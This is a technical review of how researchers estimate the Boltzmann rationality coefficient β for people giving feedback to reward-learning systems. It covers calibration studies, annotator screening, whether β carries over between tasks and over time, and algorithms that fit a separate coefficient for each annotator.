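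In a simple case, either A or B has a reward higher by 1, with equal probability. An answer from someone with β = 1 gives 0.16 bits of information on average about which is better, so a robot that assumes β = 1 for every type of feedback has no reason to prefer one type to another. If calibration gives β = 2 for comparisons and β = 0.5 for demonstrations, and the demonstration is also a choice between A and B, a comparison gives 0.47 bits on average and a demonstration gives 0.04.

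Ghosal and colleagues tried all four combinations of correct and default coefficients for choosing questions and for interpreting the answers, to find out where the correct values matter most. As described earlier, they mattered more for choosing questions in one simulation and more for interpreting answers in another. In a third, where the default was too high for every type of feedback and comparisons were the most reliable type, the correct values mattered for both. A robot that chose questions well still drew overconfident conclusions if it interpreted the answers with the default.

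### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues then recruited seven people aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons under each of five assigned rewards. The screen always showed how much each colour was worth, and reaching the goal earned another 250 points.

The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The grid advanced six steps a second, and if the person did not press a key in time, the marker kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see both paths and the number of steps spent on each colour.

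For each person, the learner fitted β to the feedback under four of the rewards, then used that β to infer the fifth from the person's feedback. Repeating this with each reward held out in turn gave five trials per person, or 35 in all.

| Feedback | Fitted β compared with β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Robot chooses between the two | Better | 0.0001 |

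The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in a chart, where the benefit looks largest when the robot chose the type of feedback. People answered the comparisons almost optimally, so a better β could not improve the results much.

These p-values may make the evidence look stronger than it is. The error bars are computed over the 35 trials, and the paper does not specify whether the t-tests are too. One person's trials are not independent, because they reflect the same habits and any two of them share three of their four calibration rewards. A safer test would average each person's five improvements and compare the seven averages with zero. That test reaches p = 0.05 only if the mean improvement is at least 0.92 times the standard deviation of those averages.

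The study shows that calibrating on 20 demonstrations from real people can improve on a poor default. Seven people are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be for people in general. The study also did not compare the fitted value with a lower default, such as 0.5, which might have given some of the same benefit without calibration. Everyone gave all 25 demonstrations before the first comparison, so practice with the rewards may explain part of the difference in reliability between demonstrations and comparisons.

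### Learning a correction instead of a coefficient

If the errors are systematic, researchers can use tasks with known rewards to learn more than a single rationality coefficient. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), tried to learn the whole process by which a person turns a reward into behaviour. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 simulated grid-world tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.

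Across 12 kinds of simulated people, planning with the inferred reward earned 89.5% of the maximum on average. The same type of network earned 79.7% when trained to imitate a Boltzmann demonstrator and 67.0% when trained to imitate a perfect one. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, learning their behaviour gave almost no advantage (91.4% against 90.7%).

With perfect demonstrators, however, the learned network reached 86.9%, whereas a method that used an exact planning calculation reached 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner outweighed the gain from learning people's biases. The approach also took thousands of tasks, whereas fitting β took 20 pieces of feedback. The comparison used a fixed Boltzmann model, so it does not show how much of the gap a calibrated β would have closed.

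*MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) applied a more limited correction to real people in a driving simulator. Participants watched recordings of a car driving towards an orange ball and turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done. A path planner and a controller supplied the best steering angle at each moment. Some people turned too far or too late, and Schrum and colleagues aimed to predict the difference between their steering and the best steering. Ghosal and colleagues cite this work as evidence that calibration is practical.

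The researchers trained a neural network on the calibration tasks of 76 people, with a short list of numbers describing each person's steering style. For each of 42 new participants, the researchers kept the network fixed and estimated only these numbers. The new participants then taught the car a different task using three methods in random order. One method copied their driving, another (DAgger) learned from their raw corrections as the car drove, and the third learned from the adjusted corrections.

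In the calibration tasks, the adjustment brought new participants' steering 37.6% closer to the best steering. The improvement was 55% for the people whose data had trained the network, so part of the correction did not transfer to new people. Cars that learned from adjusted corrections reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those that learned from raw ones, and 2.6 times as often as those that copied people's driving. The advantage over raw corrections was larger for participants who tended to steer later.

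This is strong evidence that known answers can reveal useful facts about how someone gives feedback. It is weaker evidence for using them to fit β, because the method never estimates β. A low β would make the robot give less weight to feedback from someone who steers late, whereas Schrum and colleagues shift the steering to where it should have been, which keeps the information in it.

Correcting people requires more confidence about what they want. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, an earlier pilot with 34 people, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) acknowledge that their method assumes a single best solution, although one driver may prefer the scenic route and another the fastest. The method could mistake such a preference for a steering error and remove it. A later version, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023),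 predicts a person's errors during teaching without needing the best answers at that stage.

### Questions with known answers

Researchers more often use known answers to decide whose data to keep. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each road tile cost a dollar or two. The workers practised driving, compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, and took a comprehension test. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on the test, as well as anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

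Without such screening, a single slip can ruin an estimate of β. Someone who answers 39 questions with a reward gap of 1 correctly and one with a gap of 50 incorrectly earns less than random choice would on average, so the best-fitting β is negative. The analyst can remove this person, or keep the 39 good answers by allowing for a small rate of random answers.

Screening can also inflate β if the experimenter uses the same questions to select annotators and to estimate their reliability. Suppose every annotator has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question with a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a β of 1.4. If each answers ten such questions and the experimenter keeps only those with nine or ten correct, the remaining annotators average 93%. Their fitted β is 2.6, although they are no more reliable than those removed. Estimating β from a separate set of questions avoids this.

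#### When people judge by something else

The delivery study also fitted a single scale for the reward, which amounts to calibrating one β for everybody. On withheld answers, where guessing gives an average loss of 0.69, the fit based on each clip's total reward had a loss of 0.62. That is about the loss from predicting every answer with 69% confidence and being right 69% of the time. Using *regret*, which measures how far the van's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, gave 0.57, equivalent to 74% confidence and accuracy.

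*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates the difference with two clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because the crash comes after the clip ends, but most people would probably prefer the second. A calibration based on total reward would count that preference as an error and lower β. The experimenter therefore needs to know both the assigned reward and how people apply it to the options they see.

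Instructions can change how people apply an assigned reward. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, participants saw each clip's total reward or regret on the screen. In another, they learned to calculate one of these quantities and judge by it. In both experiments, their answers fitted the intended measure significantly better than those of a control group with the same assigned reward. The researchers chose the best-fitting reward scale for each group.

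The groups in the training experiment compared the same pairs of clips, so a lower loss at the best-fitting scale implies a higher β. Training therefore raised β without changing the reward. This means a calibrated β depends on the instructions and the display as well as the person. If an experimenter calibrates β with scores on the screen and then removes them for the real task, the estimate will probably be too high.

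#### Language models

These experiments used grid worlds. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* explains that the distinction between total reward and regret matters less for most language-model training because that training usually treats a whole answer as a single step. According to the paper, its methods should be more useful for training language models on longer tasks.

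Another problem with known-answer questions for annotators of language models is that they often show which answer is better but not by how much. If one of two answers contains a deliberate arithmetic mistake and annotators prefer the correct one 90% of the time, βΔ is about 2.2. To obtain β, the experimenter would have to assign a size to the gap Δ, for example by telling annotators to deduct one point for each factual error and half a point for each unnecessary paragraph.

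Asking annotators to prefer "helpful, harmless and honest" answers does not assign them a reward in this sense, because it does not specify how much weight to give honesty relative to helpfulness. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites evidence that annotators have considerable discretion in interpreting such principles and often reach different judgements. An annotator could therefore follow the instructions carefully and still disagree with the experimenter's answer key.

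### Whether people adopt an assigned reward

The main objection to calibration is that people may not pursue an assigned reward the way they pursue their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments assume one can "incept" a reward into someone's head. They reply that they wanted to measure how much a good estimate of β matters, and chose a simple method over a practical one. They point out that calibration worked in the driving simulator but accept that it may be difficult elsewhere. They call for methods that don't need an assigned reward.

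The driving simulator addresses only part of the objection, because steering towards a ball while avoiding obstacles is an easy goal to adopt. Other calibration tasks may assign a reward that requires people to care twice as much about blue tiles as about red ones, or to ignore a risk that would normally worry them.

If people's own preferences influence their answers, the estimate of β will usually be too low. Suppose a person has a β of 2 and the gap in assigned reward is always 1. The person also likes blue tiles, which adds 1 to the gap in half the questions and subtracts 1 in the other half. They then answer 98% of the first half correctly and 50% of the second, for an overall accuracy of 74%, which gives an estimated β of about 1.05. In a real task, the liking for blue would be part of the reward to be learned, so 2 would be the right coefficient. Misunderstanding or forgetting the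 assigned reward also lowers the estimate. As explained earlier, it is usually safer for the estimate to be too low than too high.

The estimate may also be too high, because people may take more care in a test than they would at home. They may also answer differently if they know what their answers are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a desirable norm.

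The paid studies suggest that people can follow an assigned reward when it is easy to apply. Ghosal and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, with a minimum of $15, so they did not earn more by scoring well, yet they answered the comparisons almost optimally. The reward stayed on the screen, and because step counts were provided, participants had most of the arithmetic done for them. The delivery workers had to remember the values and work out the consequences themselves, and their answers were much harder to predict, even after screening. The improvement when *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* displayed the relevant totals suggests that much of this noise came from the difficulty of the judgement, not from a refusal to adopt the reward.

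Paying people according to their score would give them a financial reason to pursue the assigned reward, but it might also make them unusually careful. Randomly assigning participants to hourly pay or pay by score, with the same questions and display, would show how much the estimate of β depends on the incentive.

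## Whether a measured coefficient carries over to new tasks

Calibration yields a value of β for one task, and a robot then uses that value to interpret choices in another. Even if the value is exactly right for the calibration task, using it elsewhere rests on four assumptions:

1. The person's errors depend on reward gaps in the same way in both tasks.
2. Reward is in the same units in both.
3. The interface and the difficulty of the choices are alike.
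4. The person is as motivated and as practised in the new task as during calibration.

The user study by Ghosal and colleagues fitted β under four assigned rewards and tested it on a fifth. It met most of these conditions by design, because the grid, the controls and the pay stayed the same and only the values of the colours changed. Its results therefore support transfer between rewards within one task, but they are much weaker evidence for transfer to a different task, such as one in a kitchen.

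### When errors follow a pattern

If people followed the Boltzmann model, every assigned reward would give the same β. Ghosal and colleagues tested how much β varies across rewards for simulated people with systematic biases. For each combination of bias and reward, they computed the β that would fit best with unlimited demonstrations.

The fitted β hardly varied across rewards for myopia and extremal bias, but it varied much more for optimism and pessimism. This is likely because a myopic person applies the same discount whatever the reward is, whereas an optimist overestimates the chance of valuable outcomes. Changing the reward therefore changes the optimist's beliefs about the world and the size of the resulting errors.

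An experimenter who gets the same β under several assigned rewards has evidence that β will carry over to new tasks, but not that a learner using it will recover the true reward. At a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted β was almost the same for every reward, but many rewards also fit the behaviour equally well. A person this myopic values a reward five steps away at a hundred-thousandth of its full value, so their path reveals little about rewards beyond the nearest tiles.

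A habit can also give very different coefficients in tasks that look alike. The person who always takes the nearer of two coins had a fitted β of 1.1 when that coin was worth more in 15 of 20 tasks. The same habit gives a β of 2.9 if the nearer coin is worth more in 19 of 20 tasks, and a β of 0 if it is worth more in only 10. The person behaves the same way in each case, so β differs only because of how often the nearer coin is worth more.

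Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that such consistency is normal. They describe a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes the same longer one four days in a row. If the reward is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on day five, because it treats each day's error as independent of the last. Their alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies, so it models a person as picking one way of behaving and sticking to it. After four days on the longer route, this model predicts the same route again.

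They tested both models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The game's goal is clear, so the reward was known. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted a player's next action no better than random guessing. From less than three minutes of play, the new model learned to predict nearly as well as a neural network trained on other people's games.

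This is a serious problem for calibration. If no positive β predicts better than guessing, the best-fitting β is close to 0. But the players were not acting at random, since they repeated the same suboptimal moves, and Laidlaw and Dragan found people close enough to optimal for the new model to be useful. A robot that used this low β in another task would learn almost nothing from a fairly competent person. The result does not extend to every task, because Overcooked involves many small movements that hardly affect the score, and people may make those by habit. Such habits have less influence on a comparison between two finished trajectories.

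Systematic errors also limit how well a coefficient transfers between feedback types. Ghosal and colleagues point out that someone with false beliefs about how the world responds to actions will plan badly and give poor demonstrations. But those beliefs don't impair the person's comparisons of two completed trajectories, because comparing them requires no prediction.

### Units and stakes

The scale of the rewards can change in two ways. In the first, only the unit changes. For example, a β of 1 becomes 0.01 when rewards are measured in cents instead of dollars. This conversion is easy as long as both tasks have a known unit.

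The payoffs used to fit the coefficient must also be the ones the player faces. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fitted a coefficient to language models playing a game, using a stylised payoff formula that included a bonus for bluffing. The game had no such bonus, so the paper does not compare its values with estimates for people.

In the second kind of change, the stakes themselves grow. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time when the gap is $1, so that β is 1 per dollar. If β stays constant when all the payoffs are ten times as large, the person will pick the better option more than 99.99% of the time. But perhaps people judge payoffs relative to the range they are dealing with, so that a $10 gap in a task with large payoffs feels like a $1 gap in a task with small ones. The choice rule would then be

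P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · Δ / R)),

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs in the task and κ is a number without units. The rationality coefficient is κ/R. With κ = 2 and payoffs from $0 to $2, β is 1 per dollar. With payoffs from $0 to $20, it is 0.1 per dollar, and the person still picks the better option only 73% of the time when the gap is $10.

The economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed a rule of this type, called contextual utility, for choices between gambles. It divides the difference in value between two gambles by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes that either could produce.

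If noise adapts like this, carrying β from low stakes to high ones makes the learner far too confident. If either A or B is better by $10 and the person answers "A", a learner that assumes a β of 1 per dollar infers odds of 22,000 to 1 that A is better, when the true odds are 2.7 to 1. Carrying β from high stakes to low ones makes the learner infer too little from each answer. With an assumed β of 0.1 per dollar, it infers odds of only 1.1 to 1 from an answer about a $1 gap, when the true odds are 2.7 to 1.

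An ordinary calibration session cannot show whether noise adapts. If the experimenter mixes small and large gaps in one session, R is the same for every question, so a single β fits the answers well. To test for adaptation, the experimenter would need to compare estimates of β from two sessions, one with only small payoffs and one with only large payoffs.

Requiring the reward weights to have length 1 does not remove the problem either. In a grid with four colours, the weights 0.71, −0.71, 0 and 0 have length 1, and the best and worst colours differ by 1.42. The weights 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 also have length of about 1, but the best and worst colours differ by only 0.17. If people adapt to the range, β would be about eight times as large under the second reward. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with a constant β, so their simulations could not reveal this effect.

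### Carrying one value across games

Game theorists have studied a version of the transfer problem since McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium in 1995. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) defines this equilibrium. Each player follows the Boltzmann model, with an action's expected payoff in place of its reward, and the expected payoffs account for the other players' errors. Game theorists usually call the coefficient "precision" and write it as λ, but it plays the same role as β.

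*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) uses this model in a way that closely resembles reward learning. It uses a coefficient fitted to people's behaviour across a set of experimental games to infer a payoff that the analyst does not know. In games with two players and two actions each, a coefficient of 1.05 fit best overall. Dividing the log-odds of a player's choice by 1.05 gives the difference in expected payoff between the two actions, from which the unknown payoff can be calculated. If a player picks the first action 73% of the time, its expected payoff is 0.95 higher than that of the second.

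The answer depends on the assumption that a coefficient of 1.05 applies to this player in this game. If the correct coefficient is a tenth of that, the true difference is 9.5. Errors of this size are possible, because *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports estimates that differ by an order of magnitude across games. Play is close to the perfectly rational prediction in some games and far from it in others.

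That paper argues that some strategies attract players because they stand out, and that a model that includes this attraction can explain the same behaviour with a consistent coefficient. It therefore does not conclude that people's noise changes so much. Similarly, in the earlier example, the robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, and this missing reason for the choices distorted the estimate of β. If the paper is right, a more complete model of behaviour would make β easier to transfer, but the analyst would have to know which strategies stand out in each new game.

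### The same people in different tasks

Psychologists have tested transfer more directly by giving the same people several tasks and fitting a coefficient in each. Most are learning tasks, in which people find out by trial and error which options give rewards. The fitted model assumes that a person updates their estimate of each option's value after every outcome, then uses these estimates to choose by the Boltzmann rule. The coefficient therefore depends partly on whether the model describes learning correctly. Calibration with a displayed reward avoids this complication.

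Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave three such tasks to 291 people aged 8 to 30. In one, people learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred. In another, they looked for coins in one of two boxes, and the right box changed without warning. In the third, they learned which button went with each picture, with up to five pictures to remember at once.

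Average noise (1/β) was 0.095 in the butterfly task and 0.33 in the box task, which correspond to a β of about 10.5 and 3. For every parameter in the study, differences between tasks were larger than differences between people within a task. Eckstein and colleagues suggest that the demands of the task explain this. When the right box can change at any time, it helps to try the other one now and then, and the model counts these tries as noise.

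If one option is worth 0.3 more than the other and the correct β is 3, people pick the better option 71% of the time. A learner that carries over a β of 10.5 predicts 96%. Its average log loss is 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by assuming that people choose at random and the 0.60 it would get with the correct β. In the opposite case, using 3 when the correct β is 10.5 raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.38, which is still better than assuming random choice.

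How noisy a person is relative to others carries over somewhat better. After adjusting for age, noise in the butterfly task predicted noise in the box task (standardised coefficient 0.28) and in the picture task (0.19). Noise in the box task and noise in the picture task did not significantly predict each other. The butterfly task shares more design features with each of the other two than they share with each other, so similarity between tasks seems to matter.

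Estimation error weakens correlations between tasks, so Eckstein and colleagues also simulated people whose parameters did not change between tasks, and fitted the models to them in the same way. For two of the three pairs of tasks, noise was significantly less correlated among real people than among simulated ones. Much of the gap therefore comes from real differences in how people behave from task to task.

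Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, found a similar pattern in 548 people who did five tasks online. Among parameters that supposedly measure the same thing in different tasks, only the ones that act like β were correlated. The strongest correlation, 0.23, was between a task with four doors whose payoffs drifted over time and a task about exploring two slot machines. Fitting one model to both tasks and allowing for uncertainty in the estimates raised it to 0.35.

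The correlations were higher in *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of 93 people aged 12 to 42. The study compared a task about pressing a button or holding back with two others, one in which the better option sometimes switched and one with two choices in a row. Its model has separate sensitivities to good and bad outcomes, and higher sensitivity means less noise. Sensitivity to good outcomes in the button task correlated at 0.43 to 0.52 with the matching measures in the other tasks. These correlations are not adjusted for age, but age probably explains little of them, since it correlated at only 0.24 with sensitivity in the button task. Sensitivity to bad outcomes did not carry over in the same way.

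The last column of the table converts each correlation r into the chance that two randomly chosen people rank in the same order on both tasks. If the measurements are normally distributed, this chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which is 50% when r is zero.

| Study | Tasks | Correlation or coefficient | Same order in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckstein and colleagues | Butterflies and boxes | 0.28 | 59% |
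| Eckstein and colleagues | Butterflies and pictures | 0.19 | 56% |
| Eckstein and colleagues | Boxes and pictures | 0.04 | 51% |
| Pike and colleagues | Doors and slot machines | 0.23 (0.35 in a joint model) | 57% (61%) |
| Scholz and colleagues | Button and switching options | 0.47 | 66% |
| Scholz and colleagues | Button and two choices in a row | 0.43 and 0.52 | 64% and 67% |

A measured coefficient may carry over between tasks partly because it reflects effort. Eckstein and colleagues found that the largest difference between people across all their measures grouped noisy choices with missed trials, slow responses and low accuracy. Someone bored by experiments may choose noisily in all of them and still choose carefully when instructing a robot at home.

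### The same task two weeks later

When people repeat the same task after a break, the units, interface and difficulty stay the same, so any difference between a person's two coefficients comes from change in the person or error in the estimate. Researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets exactly the same value both times and about 0 if the first value gives no information about the second.

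Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart. In a gambling task, where people chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 bet, the intraclass correlation for β was 0.80. In a learning task with four options, it was 0.52 for reward sensitivity. The researchers had adjusted the bets in the gambling task to each person, which helped by avoiding questions too easy to reveal much about β. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* reports only 0.34 for reward sensitivity in people measured repeatedly with a learning game.

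How stable a person's β appears over time depends partly on how it is estimated. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, tested 69 people on a two-option learning task and retested them five weeks later. In one of their best-fitting models, the correlation in β between the two sessions was 0.07 when they fitted each person separately by maximum likelihood, and 0.41 when they used a hierarchical method, which pulls each estimate towards the group average. They then simulated people whose parameters never changed, and found correlations of 0.54 and 0.81 for the same two methods. A stable person can therefore appear unstable after 160 choices, although the real people were less consistent than the simulated ones with either method.

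Mkrtchian and colleagues also tested whether parameters estimated from the first session could predict choices in the second. In the gambling task, the model gave an average probability of 68% to the option the person chose, compared with 50% for guessing. A person's own parameters predicted significantly better than the group average. In the learning task, the figure was 42%, compared with 25% for guessing, but a person's own parameters had no significant advantage over the group average. These predictions used all the parameters together, so they do not isolate β's contribution. Still, if individual estimates add so little when the learning task is repeated, they are unlikely to add much in a different task.

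### Changes with practice

People usually become more consistent as they gain experience. Mkrtchian and colleagues found that β in the gambling task was 0.44 standard deviations higher in the second session. The task gave no feedback, so people could not have learned from its outcomes which bets to take. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* found that sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first day and day 3, then levelled off, in a task where people had to either press a button or hold back.

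If practice raises β from 1 to 3, a person who picked the better of two options 73% of the time at a reward gap of 1 will pick it 95% of the time. An experimenter who calibrates on the first day will then underestimate β for the rest of the week, which mostly wastes information. Overestimating β is more dangerous, and it can happen when a person gets good at the calibration task during a long session and the robot then applies the measured β to a real task that is new to them. In this example, the robot would be 95% sure that the person had picked the better option, when they do so only 73% of the time.

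Games show the same trend. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) lets the coefficient change exponentially with the number of games played, and finds that it rises. However, a model with a constant coefficient and a few players who always pass fits the choices better. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) also treats the coefficient as a measure of experience, but argues that in some games it cannot rise indefinitely, because above a certain value the players' adjustments to one another may no longer settle down.

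#### Better knowledge or steadier choices

A rise in measured β can mean that people choose more consistently, or that they have learned more about what the options are worth. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model the second possibility in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, using examples such as a person who tries several film genres before finding out that they like thrillers. In the model, β stays constant, and the person applies the Boltzmann rule to their current estimate of the reward, which becomes more accurate over time.

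Suppose option A is better than option B by 1, and a person whose β is 2 has no idea at first which is better. If an analyst knows the true gap and assumes the person knows it too, the analyst's estimate of β will rise as the person learns which is better.

| Stage | Gap the person believes in | A over B | β the analyst fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |
| Late | 1 | 88% | 2 |

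The choices identify only the product of β and the gap the person believes exists, so we cannot tell from them which of the two has changed. This matters for transfer because knowledge about A and B is useless in a task with other options, where the person will start again from the top row. Steadier use of the controls, however, would carry over to any task with the same controls.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can still learn the reward from such a person. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and finds the reward for which the Boltzmann model gives those frequencies. Early mistakes matter less as choices accumulate. In the example, if the person makes 20 choices at the early stage and 80 at the late stage, they pick A 80% of the time on average, and the observer estimates a gap of 0.71. With 980 late choices instead of 80, the estimate is 0.96.

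The observer needs to know β to recover the sizes of the rewards, because the proof fixes their sum but not their scale. An observer who assumes half the true β will estimate twice the true gap between rewards, even after seeing unlimited choices. Without the Boltzmann assumption, if the observer knows only that the learner's average loss shrinks to zero, the paper proves that no method can guarantee recovering the sizes of the rewards. The observer can hope to learn only which option is best. The results are purely theoretical, and the paper does not test them on people.

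### What carries over best

The absolute value of β is the least safe quantity to carry over to a new task. It depends on the unit of reward, differed more than threefold between the butterfly and box tasks, and can triple within days on a single task.

The ratio between two people's coefficients seems more likely to carry over than the coefficients themselves, because it would stay the same if a new task multiplied everyone's β by the same factor. A learner needs only these ratios to weigh one person's answers against another's. But Eckstein and colleagues' figures suggest that the ratios change between tasks. The standard deviation of noise between people was 9% of the average in the butterfly task and 45% in the box task, and these percentages would be equal if the ratios had stayed the same. Differences in how strongly the fitting methods pull people towards the average could explain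 part of the gap, though a factor of five is a lot to explain that way.

Ratios of β between feedback types are even less certain to carry over, because they depend on the interface. For example, slowing down the grid in Ghosal and colleagues' user study would probably raise β for demonstrations without changing β for comparisons. None of these studies measured the same ratio in two tasks.

How people rank from noisy to consistent carries over only weakly to new tasks. With correlations between 0.2 and 0.5, the more consistent of two people in one task is also the more consistent in the other 56% to 67% of the time. This is enough to be useful across a large group of annotators, but it is a poor basis for trusting one particular person over another.

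The evidence therefore favours measuring the average β afresh in the new task, even with only a few people, and using an individual's earlier result as a small adjustment. For example, a person whose noise in the butterfly task is 0.104, one standard deviation above average, would have a β of 9.6 in the box task if the value carried over unchanged. A better prediction starts from the box task's average noise of 0.33 and adds 0.28 of its standard deviation of 0.15. This gives a noise of 0.37 and a β of 2.7, close to the β of 3 predicted for someone with no earlier result.

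## Estimating a coefficient for each person

Calibration estimates each person's coefficient separately, using tasks with a preset reward. When several people judge the same options, a researcher can instead compare their choices. If they share the same reward, any difference in how reliably they pick the better option must come from their coefficients. The researcher can then identify the ratio between two people's coefficients, but not the value of either one.

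### Ratios between people

Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same question many times. Ana picks A over B 88% of the time (log-odds of 2), and Ben does so 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). In the Boltzmann model, each person's log-odds equal their coefficient β times the reward gap Δ, which is the same for both. Dividing 2 by 0.5 cancels Δ, so Ana's β is four times Ben's.

The general proof is just as short. Take two explanations, (β₁, β₂, Δ) and (β₁′, β₂′, Δ′), that predict the same choices by both people on a pair whose gap is not zero. Then

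β₁Δ = β₁′Δ′ and β₂Δ = β₂′Δ′.

Dividing one equation by the other gives β₁/β₂ = β₁′/β₂′, so every explanation that fits has the same ratio of coefficients. Their absolute values remain undetermined, as they do for one person.

A common way to fix the scale is to require the average of log β to be zero, which makes the geometric mean of the coefficients 1. Ana then has a β of 2, Ben has 0.5, and the reward gap is 1. Each person's β is relative to the group. If Carl joins and answers the same question with log-odds of 4, Ana's β becomes 1.26, Ben's 0.31 and Carl's 2.52, even though Ana and Ben answer as before.

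Two people can answer different questions, but their questions must involve a common gap in reward. If Ana compares A with B, Ben can compare A with C and C with B, because those two gaps add up to the gap between A and B. Sharing one option is not enough. If Ana compares only A with B and Ben only B with C, any ratio of their coefficients fits, since the two gaps can have any sizes. Shared features also create overlap, because two different questions about a robot's smoothness both depend on the same weight.

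Estimating ratios precisely takes a lot of data. If the 88% and 62% came from 100 answers each, a 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.7 to 9.5. Most of that uncertainty comes from Ben's log-odds, which are close to zero.

Money can supply the missing absolute values. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a planner who attaches different payments to two options, A and B, and asks a person to choose. The payment adds to the option's utility, so the log-odds of choosing A are β times the sum of the utility gap and the payment gap. Someone who picks A half the time without a payment, and 73% of the time when A comes with an extra dollar, has a β of 1 per dollar. This works for a single person and doesn't require a shared reward. But a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a low β per dollar could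 reflect wealth instead of carelessness.

### Fitting everyone at once

Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, proposed an algorithm that jointly estimates each trainer's coefficient and the items' utilities (the paper's term for rewards). It assumes that the trainers share the same utilities, and it recovers the ratios of their coefficients without calibration data. Yamagata and colleagues also analysed how assuming equal rationality affects the accuracy of the utilities. In an action-advice experiment, where agents built their policies using the learnt utilities as rewards, the joint method performed better.

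The harm from assuming equal rationality depends on who answers which questions. If Ana and Ben both answer every question equally often, pooling their answers still ranks each pair correctly but distorts the sizes of the reward gaps. With coefficients of 2 and 0.5, a gap of 3 looks only 2.1 times as large as a gap of 1.

If people answer different questions, fitting one coefficient to all of them can reverse the ranking of the options. Suppose X is better than Z by 1, and Y is better than Z by 2. Ana compares X with Z, and her log-odds of choosing X are 2. Ben compares Y with Z, and his log-odds of choosing Y are only 1. A learner that gives Ana and Ben the same coefficient ranks X above Y, although Y is better by 1.

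#### A worked algorithm

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give a fast method for the same model. Because the likelihood depends on products of unknowns, a search over everything at once can get stuck. With the rewards held fixed, however, finding the coefficients is easy, and the reverse is also true. Their algorithm uses this in three steps:

1. For each answer i by person s, compute η = β × d, where d is the current reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. Then compute a weight κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), which is ¼ when η is zero and shrinks as η moves away from zero.
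2. Set each person's coefficient to β = Σd / (2Σκd²), summing over that person's answers.
3. Solve a set of linear equations for the rewards, in which each answer has weight β²κ.

The algorithm alternates between steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then returns to step 1. Suppose a person answers ten questions, each with a gap of 1, and gets eight right, so that Σd is 8 − 2 = 6. With the rewards held fixed and β starting at 1, the estimate rises to 1.30, then 1.36, and converges on ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the value that logistic regression would give.

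Shejole and colleagues allow negative coefficients, for people who tend to pick the worse option. A negative number has no real logarithm, so they can't use the average-log convention. They instead shift the rewards to average zero and rescale them to a root-mean-square size of 1, adjusting the coefficients to compensate. Allowing negative values also creates a new ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and every coefficient leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researcher therefore has to add an assumption, such as that most people prefer the better option.

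They tested the method on two datasets with known answers. In one, workers judged which of two photographed people was older, and in the other, which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often the fitted rewards ranked two items correctly.

| Dataset | Workers | Answers per worker | Same β for everyone | Separate β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 4,091 | 61 | 79.01% | 79.21% |
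| Reading | 624 | 19 | 68.04% | 69.59% |

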